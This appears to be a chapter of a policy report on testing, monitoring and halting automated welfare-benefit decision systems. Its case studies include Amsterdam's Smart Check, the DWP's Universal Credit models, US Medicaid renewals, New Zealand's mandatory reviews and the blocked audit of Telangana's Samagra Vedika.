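Repeating a failed test makes an eventual pass weaker evidence that the system is accurate enough. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. After a failure, the agency should find and fix the cause before it draws a new sample, and it should publish the result of every attempt.

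Each group in the sheet of limits needs its own sample here too. A group that receives 2% of denials would supply about six of the 300, and even if all six were correct, its true error rate could be nearly 40%.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to flag social assistance applications for staff to investigate. A 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported that an early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The city adjusted the training data, which reduced the difference in tests, and then piloted the model on real applications in 2023. The city dropped the model after it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often in the pilot and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

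Tests on old files had suggested the bias was largely fixed, and only new applications showed that it had moved to other groups. A silent stage might have revealed this without involving any applicants. But the live pilot was small, the city measured the right things, and officials accepted a disappointing result. An agency that has spent years and a large budget on a model will find it hard to accept such a result, so it should set the condition for stopping before the pilot begins.

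### Britain's model for choosing reviews

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now at a similar point with Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Staff carry out Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether people already receiving the benefit are getting the right amount. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department was testing an AI model to help choose which claims to review. The department says staff will make every decision.

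The department's earlier statements about these reviews were narrow. In December 2024 a minister told parliament that "algorithm driven risk scoring" was not used to select cases for them, as Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says that automation helps to select them. These statements could both be true if the department used fixed rules without scores. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, and with what results for different groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) shows that the department gave no figures and replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". Using AI to select claims for a review of whether the payment is correct would not contradict that answer, but a reader could easily have concluded that no AI was selecting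 claimants for checks.

The department has published no comparable bias findings for the new model, but it has for the older Advances model, which scores requests from new claimants who need money before their first payment and refers the riskiest to staff. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how likely the model was to refer requests from different groups, and how likely staff were to turn down the requests it referred, in the year to March 2025. The department counts a referral as correct if staff turn the request down. On both measures, a value of 1 means the same likelihood as the comparison group.

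| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Suppose the model refers ten of every 1,000 requests from people aged 35–44, and four of the ten are correct. It would then refer 28 of every 1,000 from people aged 55–65, and only six or seven would be correct. The older group would have about 21 wrong referrals per 1,000 requests, compared with six in the younger group. For people aged 66 and over, the referral ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

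The results for non-UK nationals show why an agency should look at both measures. The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and staff confirmed referrals at about the same rate for both groups. The model therefore also sent more than twice as large a share of non-UK nationals' requests to staff by mistake. An agency that looked only at the confirmation rates might conclude that the model treats both groups equally.

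The department concluded that there were minimal concerns about discrimination or harm, but it decided to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality. It argued that a person decides every referred case, and that approved requests took a median of only one day longer than those with no fraud check. Even a delay that short may matter to someone with no money for food. The median also doesn't show how long the longest waits were, and it leaves out people whom staff wrongly turned down.

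Other groups might fare worse without anyone knowing. The department did not test for differences by race, sex or disability because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions. Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, was more satisfied. After seeing classified information, it accepted in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That does not explain the 2.27, because a model can produce different results for different nationalities without using nationality, if it uses other details that vary with it.

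The Advances model has two safeguards that the review model should also have. Staff receive a mixture of high-risk and randomly chosen requests, and DWP says staff aren't shown a risk score or told whether the model referred a request. The random cases let the department measure how much the model improves on random selection. In 2024–25, it was 2.9 times as good at finding fraudulent requests.

Before the department widens its test of the review model, it should meet at least three further conditions. It should collect enough equality data during the test to compare groups by race, sex and disability, even if that requires a separate survey. It should count underpayments as well as overpayments, because reviewers using a model trained only on overpayments would be directed to people who may owe money and not to people who were underpaid. It should also measure the burden that reviews place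 on people whose claims are correct.

Little is known about that burden. Big Brother Watch complains that the department demands documents with minimal explanation. The scheme has grown rapidly since 2022 and will reach millions of people, but *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of these reviews, and it is based on interviews with 22 claimants. Interviews can reveal what goes wrong, but the department would need a random survey to find out how often. It should also report how many people lost their benefit because they did not reply, since a count of staff decisions would not include them.

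In October 2026 the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* found that the department pilots and refines new ideas before scaling them up, but could apply good practice more consistently and share what it learns more effectively.

### The cost of waiting

The main objection to staging is that delay also harms people. While an agency tests a better system, the old one continues to make mistakes, and people who might have had a decision in a day wait for weeks. If Andhra Pradesh had delayed Smartcards everywhere for another year, pensioners and labourers would have lost a year of extra money. Fraud continues in the meantime. The DWP has promised £14.6 billion in gross savings from fraud, error and debt work by 2030–31, so it has reason to move quickly.

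Whether waiting is better depends on how sure the agency is that the system works. Suppose a good system would prevent 1,000 wrongful denials a month nationwide, a bad one would cause an extra 4,000, and the agency would need six months of live results to tell which it has. It can launch everywhere or begin with a tenth of the country.

| | If the system is good | If the system is bad |
|---|---|---|
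| Launch everywhere | 6,000 wrongful denials prevented | 24,000 caused |
| Launch in a tenth of the country | 600 prevented | 2,400 caused |

If the agency is 70% sure that the system is good, launching everywhere would cause an average of 3,000 extra wrongful denials over the six months, compared with 300 for the smaller launch. If it is 95% sure, launching everywhere would prevent an average of 4,500 wrongful denials and the smaller launch only 450, so the smaller launch would be the worse choice. On these figures, the two launches would have the same average effect on wrongful denials at 80%.

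An agency is unlikely to have good grounds for 95% confidence before it has live results. Jharkhand's officials had a sensible theory about both reforms, but the first did not reduce leakage and the second led to shortages within a month. Silent running and the advice stage can raise the agency's confidence while affecting few people, and a system that does very well in both could reasonably skip to a larger live group.

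Staging often adds less delay than critics assume, since few agencies can launch everywhere at once. Both Indian states had to install thousands of machines and train the people who used them, so some places would have had to wait anyway. Randomising which ones waited gave the researchers a comparison group at little extra cost. In the school system that Legara and colleagues describe, the longest delay came from negotiating access to schools, and a shorter pilot would not have avoided it.

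An agency can also widen automatic approvals of clear claims early, while flags and refusals go through every gate. Each stage should have a deadline as well as a limit. If the agency has not finished its checks by then, the named official should have to publish the reason and the number of people still waiting for a decision under the old process.

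## Monitoring after launch and outside power to stop the system

A system that has passed every test can still go wrong after launch. Parliament may change the rules, the supplier may replace the model, or new claimants may differ from the people in the pilot. The agency therefore has to keep checking the system, and somebody outside the agency needs the power to switch it off.

### What the logs leave out

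A system's log records only the cases that reach it. Suppose 1,000 eligible people want a benefit. The form is online only, so 120 never apply and another 80 give up halfway. The software wrongly refuses 30 of the rest, and six of those appeal. Of the 230 people who have gone without, the decision log includes only 30 and the appeals file only six. If the agency made the form harder, its log might look better, because more of the people it would have wrongly refused would give up first.

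Agencies can also fail to record basic facts about people they do know about. CPAG, a British child poverty charity, is acting for a woman whose Universal Credit the DWP suspended over a doubt about her past right to live in the country. The department asked her for information six weeks later. Six months after that, her benefit was still suspended, though she had replied within days and asked for updates more than 30 times. The department says it has no data on the average length of suspensions, so it would struggle to notice if they were getting longer.

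### Finding the people who are missing

Four kinds of check can find people whom the logs miss. The deadlines below are suggestions, and each needs a named official.

| Check | What it can find | Who acts | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recheck of denials and ended cases | Wrong decisions that nobody appealed | Head of the quality team | Restores payment within two days, reports the error rate monthly |
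| Household survey | People who never applied or gave up | Head of the programme | Publishes a plan within three months |
| Complaints by office and group | Faults that affect one place or one kind of person | Service manager | Searches for similar cases within two working days |
| Alarm on sudden falls in caseload | Mass cut-offs | Duty manager | Investigates the same day |

The random recheck has to include cases that ended because someone didn't reply, since agencies often don't count these as denials. If staff recheck 200 ended cases in a month and find 12 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 10%. If the agency ended 5,000 cases that month, it probably cut off between 150 and 500 people wrongly. This estimate is imprecise but enough to justify an investigation.

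New Zealand already checks a representative sample of its benefit clients. RNZ's *Almost a quarter of beneficiaries being paid incorrectly* (2024) reports that officials correctly assessed 77.6% of them in 2023/24, against a target of 95%. A yearly figure can reveal a long-standing problem, but it comes far too late to catch a fault that stops people's payments this week.

Household surveys are slower still, but they can find problems that a check of files can't. In December 2024, New Zealand published its first survey of whether clients were getting their full and correct entitlement, and four in ten were not getting the right amount (RNZ, 2024). Smaller payments, such as the disability allowance, were wrong more often than the main benefits. Because the survey covered only existing clients, finding people who gave up would require interviewers to visit randomly chosen households, including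 ones that receive nothing.

Complaint figures leave out people who don't know how to complain, so the agency should compare complaints per 1,000 recipients and phone a sample of people wherever the rate is unusually low. A current language model can sort call notes and letters by the fault they describe, so that the agency can see when 40 people are reporting the same problem in different words and languages.

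An alarm on falling caseloads should track each office separately. If an office has 10,000 recipients and about 200 leave in a normal month, chance alone would rarely push departures above 250. An alarm set at 250 would therefore catch a fault that cut off another 200 people. Across 100 such offices, the same fault would raise national departures only from 20,000 to 20,200, which nobody would notice. Departures also vary with harvests and school terms, so the agency should base each office's alarm on the same month in earlier years.

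A machine-learning model needs a further check because a supplier's update can suddenly change its answers. The agency can keep a few thousand past claims with known correct results and run them through the model every week and before any new version goes live. The official responsible for the model should keep the old version in use until the new one passes.

### Medicaid renewals in 2023

US states kept most people on Medicaid during the Covid-19 pandemic and began checking eligibility again in 2023. Federal rules require a state to first try to renew each person's coverage using information it already has, such as wage records, which officials call an *ex parte* renewal. The state should ask the person for more information only if that fails.

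In many states the software applied this test to households instead of individuals. Suppose a mother and two children live on 160% of the poverty line, in a state with a limit of 133% for adults and 250% for children. According to the wage data, the children qualify but the mother may not. The software sends the household a form, and if nobody returns it, all three lose their cover. CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid and CHIP, the related insurance programme for children, explains in *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements* (2023) that the error mostly affected children because their income limits are generally higher.

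In the state's records, these children would have looked like members of a family that hadn't returned its paperwork. But the state also had the result of the automatic check, which showed they were eligible.

On 30 August 2023 CMS told every state to check whether its system had this fault and report back. Healthcare Finance News reports that 30 said it did, which CBS News breaks down as 29 states and the District of Columbia. CMS ordered them to pause the affected terminations and restore people's cover retroactively, according to AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2023). By 21 September CMS had announced that nearly 500,000 people would be reinstated, according to its *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). It couldn't say how many of them were children. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that the error had affected more than 100,000 people, Becker's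 Payer Issues reports.

The three-week response was fast, but the fault had already been cutting people off for months. Colorado corrected its software in mid-October and arranged to restore cover for people it had dropped from May to August, according to HCPF's *Reinstatement for Ex Parte Individuals* (2023). Retroactive cover can pay an old medical bill, but it can't help a child whose parents cancelled an appointment because they were uninsured. The federal count also relied on states to diagnose their own software, so a state that misunderstood its system could have wrongly reported that it worked correctly.

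Rechecking a small sample of terminations would probably have exposed the error much earlier. States had removed at least 7.1 million people by 20 September, so the 500,000 were roughly 7% of the total. At that rate, a random sample of 50 terminations would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of these cases. Reviewers would have needed to check each family member separately to avoid repeating the software's mistake.

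### New Zealand's suspended payments

In June 2025 New Zealand's parliament passed a law requiring the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) to review certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks. The government rushed the law through, and *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis* (2026), from the opposition Labour Party, says it skipped the committee stage, where the public could have commented. *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Regulations 2025* (2025), from the Office of the Minister for Social Development and Employment, acknowledges that the official impact analysis only partly met the required standard and that consultation would have been useful. According to the Parliamentary Counsel Office, the reviews were part of an automation package that the government expected to save NZ$158 million.

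The reviews began in March 2026 and will cover about 330,000 people a year. MSD asks each person to confirm or update their circumstances by a set date, and suspends payments to those who don't. In *Introducing mandatory reviews* (2025), MSD had sought permission for software to carry out the reviews and act on the results. For similar reviews of other benefits, MSD's *Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) describes software that starts the review, requests the information, and suspends or cancels the payment if the client doesn't complete the review. But MSD doesn't automate decisions in reviews of two emergency benefits, according to Work and Income's *Review of decision for Mandatory Reviews*.

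The ministry had intended most pensioners to keep their Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating, even if they missed the review date, but nobody wrote that exemption into the law. As a result, 16,270 pensioners and veterans had the payment suspended, according to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026).

The other failure was a backlog. MSD had expected a third of those who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did. Only about 46% of people replied online, and a routine software patch disrupted the emails telling clients that they had a letter waiting. Some people who had answered on time lost their payments because staff hadn't yet processed their replies. The backlog led to suspensions for 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 on supplementary assistance, with some people in both groups. Some got their payments back before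 the next one was due. The average arrears were NZ$390 for main benefits and NZ$140 for supplementary assistance.

| Cause | Kind of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The law lacked an exemption | Drafting | Pensioners lost heating payments |
| MSD underestimated the work | Planning and staffing | Replies waited too long |
| A patch disrupted email notices | IT maintenance | More people contacted MSD, adding to the work |
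| The process suspended people whose replies were waiting | Design of the review process | The backlog became missed payments |

People lost money because the process let suspensions go ahead while their replies sat unread in the queue. One extra condition in the software could have prevented this. The backlog alone would only have delayed the reviews. Automation didn't cause the staff shortage or the drafting mistake, and a clerk would have had to apply the same law. MSD's findings don't show how many of these suspensions software made without human involvement.

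*Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), from the PSA, the union for many public servants, blames job cuts. Labour puts these at up to 700. MSD blames its forecast. Both explanations may be right, because an office with spare staff can cope with a bad forecast. The union also predicts more errors as automation grows. Whether that happens depends on the design, since MSD could have automated the renewals and left every suspension to a person.

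On 30 April, two days after that year's payments began, a staff member asked why a client's heating payment had stopped. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* (2026) reports that staff, clients and MPs' offices raised more questions over the next three months. The ministry treated these as individual cases and replied that the system was working as the law intended. Senior leaders learned of the full problem on 13 August, 105 days after the first query.

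The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, then told parliament he was confident that nobody had missed a payment because of processing delays. The responsible minister, Louise Upston, was also asked whether this had happened and first said no, then "possibly", according to Crimp (2026), in *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out*. Luxon later apologised for the suspensions but said his statement had been correct at the time. To find out how many people the backlog had affected, staff had to go through 51,000 client files one by one, which would take 8,500 hours at ten minutes a file.

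MSD has repaid the arrears and accepted the review's four recommendations, which include better monitoring of complaints and system faults after a launch. The law doesn't entitle people to compensation for the suspension itself.

Both the Medicaid error and the New Zealand backlog left contradictions in the agencies' own records. The American children had passed the eligibility check but lost their coverage, and the New Zealanders had replied but had their payments suspended. An agency can search for such contradictions every night. The duty manager should restore the coverage or payments the next morning and investigate afterwards. The search wouldn't have caught the missing exemption, because the records agreed with the law. To catch it, someone had to respond to the first query by checking whether the result matched the policy's purpose.

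In May 2026, as those queries accumulated, parliament was debating a bill to widen the ministry's use of automated decisions, again under urgency. Crimp reports in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* that supporters promised to automate only simple rules and have people make decisions that needed judgement. MSD said the changes would not involve generative AI. Opponents cited Robodebt and objected to the lack of consultation. The suspensions support the opponents' case for scrutiny, since a simple rule was enough to stop thousands of payments.

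Outsiders would have had trouble finding all this automation in advance. In October 2025 the ministry's website listed only two automated processes, according to MSD's *Official Information Act request* (2025). The ministry was also using software to grant heating payments and run annual reviews. Its internal standard applied to new processes, which may explain why the list left out older ones.

### The audit that Amnesty International couldn't finish

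Amnesty International spent 2023 trying to test Samagra Vedika, Telangana's record-matching system. An auditor would ideally have the system's data, code and documentation, but the state withheld the code and data, citing the rights of its supplier, Posidex. Indian law lets officials release commercially sensitive information when the public interest justifies it, but Amnesty says the state didn't consider this.

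The researchers' next plan was to buy access to EntityMatch, the general matching product from Posidex on which the state's system is based. They would submit invented records and see which ones the software linked. They could make these records realistic because answers to earlier information requests had described the structure of the state's databases. The test might show, for instance, whether certain kinds of names produced more false matches.

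The researchers never ran the audit because the software cost too much. Buying it might also have required a confidentiality agreement. They acknowledge that even a completed audit would have been incomplete evidence, because Telangana's version could use different settings. The failed audit shows that a state can give a company a central role in welfare decisions without keeping any practical way for outsiders to examine the result, but it doesn't show how accurate Samagra Vedika is.

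Telangana could have avoided most of these obstacles when it negotiated the contract:

| Obstacle | Contract term |
|---|---|
| The state said the supplier had rights over the code and data | The agency owns the data and results, and its chosen auditors may inspect the code, settings and documents |
| Access was too expensive | The supplier provides a free test copy with the same version and thresholds as the live system |
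| Buyers might have to sign a confidentiality agreement | Auditors may publish error rates and methods, but not personal data or security details |
| Outsiders couldn't see how the system reached its matches | The agency holds complete logs of inputs, scores, versions and results in a format it can read without the supplier |

The agency also needs exit rights, or it may be unable to act on a damning audit. It should be able to suspend the software without a penalty, export its records in a standard format, and get the supplier's help for, say, six months while it moves to another system. The supplier should have to announce updates in advance and keep the previous version available.

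Suppliers can reasonably object that competitors might copy their code, or that fraudsters might use it to learn how to evade the system. A test copy on the agency's computers addresses much of this objection, because an auditor can submit thousands of invented records and measure the errors without seeing the code. The agency can publish the findings and still restrict access to the code. It should settle these terms before it signs the contract, because a supplier has little reason to grant them once the agency depends on its product.

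### Who can halt a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already requires some of these rights. When a federal department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it and to authorise outside auditors. The directive is one of four sets of rules an agency might look to, which differ in whom they bind and who can stop a system.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Who can halt a system | Evidence of compliance |
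|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI, including public bodies | The agency or a national regulator | None yet for high-risk duties |
| US federal memorandum | Federal agencies | The agency itself | Agencies' own inventories and waiver reports |
| Canadian directive | Federal departments | The department or the Treasury Board | Impact assessments that departments publish |
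| UN safeguards | Nobody | Nobody | Examples from countries that choose to take part |

The EU AI Act gives outsiders the most power. It classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. An agency will have to monitor such a system, suspend it if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the regulator. The regulator will be able to order corrections or take the system out of use. But these duties now apply only from 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well they work. The Act also requires agencies to keep logs for at least six months, a minimum that is too short for benefits, given that Robodebt ran for more than four years.

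The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum covers federal AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people. It gave agencies a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing, continued monitoring and a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, although its own chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, which run food assistance, Medicaid and unemployment insurance, so it doesn't govern the tools in Michigan or Nevada. A later administration can also withdraw it.

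Canada's directive binds federal departments as government policy, not as a law with its own regulator. Departments must publish an impact assessment and monitor results, and high-impact systems need a backup plan. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, must approve systems in the highest impact category. A published assessment lets outsiders see what a department promised, but they would need audits or error rates to know whether it kept the promise.

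The UN safeguards for DPI are voluntary. When they were published in September 2024, a group with 12 representatives from development banks and other international organisations agreed to support their adoption and regularly monitor the effects of DPI, according to UNDP's *UN Releases Universal DPI Safeguards Framework* (2024). United Nations University also contributes to work on monitoring national adoption. Groups of officials and experts will work on a practical guide and a third version of the framework until September 2027, according to CADE Project's *Applications open for 2026–2027 DPI Safeguards Working Groups* (2026). The safeguards could gain some force if development banks made them a condition of loans, or if governments copied them into contracts.

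Another gap in the EU and US rules is that they exclude software that follows only rules written by people. Even if they applied there, they would probably not cover the Medicaid renewals or New Zealand's suspensions. Canada's directive covers both fixed rules and learned models, which makes more sense for benefits because a family loses the same money either way.

In the Medicaid case, CMS could order a pause because an ordinary federal benefits rule already required states to assess each person. It didn't have to decide whether the software counted as AI. A country without a body like CMS could give the power to pause a system to an ombudsman or a national auditor. Australia's proposed bill would let its Ombudsman audit automated systems, but an auditor who finds people losing benefits also needs a way to stop the losses quickly.

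### Stop rules

An agency should decide before launch what would make it stop. Jharkhand paused its ration reform only after four months, and officials in the middle of a crisis will always have reasons to wait another week. These are sample rules, and the numbers are illustrative:

| Trigger | What stops | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monthly recheck shows wrongful denials above the limit | Refusals that rely on the system | Head of benefits | Two working days |
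| Departures from one office pass its alarm level without a known cause | All payment stops in that office | Duty manager | Same day |
| Staff find 20 people with the same fault | The rule or model behind it, everywhere | Service manager | One working day |
| Unread replies will miss their deadline | Suspensions for everyone in the queue | Nobody: the software does it automatically | Immediately |
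| The supplier changes the model without approval | The new version | Technical lead | Immediately |

The pause rule should apply by default. An official who wants to keep the system running after a trigger would have to publish the reason and the number of people at risk, and the ombudsman or auditor could overrule that decision. If the official misses the deadline, the ombudsman or auditor should be able to order the pause.

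In most cases the agency can stop the part of the system that takes benefits away and let approvals continue, unless the fault affects approvals too. CMS, for example, paused the affected terminations while states continued to renew people automatically. Officials will be more willing to use a partial stop because it disrupts less.

The agency also needs a fallback process for when the system is stopped, and doing all the work by hand is often impossible. MSD estimated that granting the Winter Energy Payment manually to more than 900,000 people would take about 600 full-time staff for eight weeks, and no ministry will keep that many staff in reserve. For existing recipients, the agency can instead repeat the last correct payment, as it would in an outage, which takes very little staff time.

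New claims need people to decide them when the software is stopped. Suppose software normally decides 28,000 of the 40,000 claims an agency receives each month. If a manual decision takes half an hour and each official has 120 hours a month for casework, replacing the software would take about 117 officials. An agency that keeps 40 trained people available could decide 9,600 of these claims a month. They should start with claimants who have no other income, while the agency makes provisional payments to the rest.

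Those 40 people can spend normal months on the random rechecks, which keeps their knowledge of the rules current. The agency should not count cutting their posts among the savings it expects from automation, and should give them paper forms, current manuals and access to records that doesn't depend on the supplier.

Before restarting the system, the agency should identify the cause, repay everyone affected and pass a new random check. The official who approves the restart shouldn't be the one responsible for the system's savings target. If the agency can't find the cause by a fixed date, it should end the contract and use its exit rights.
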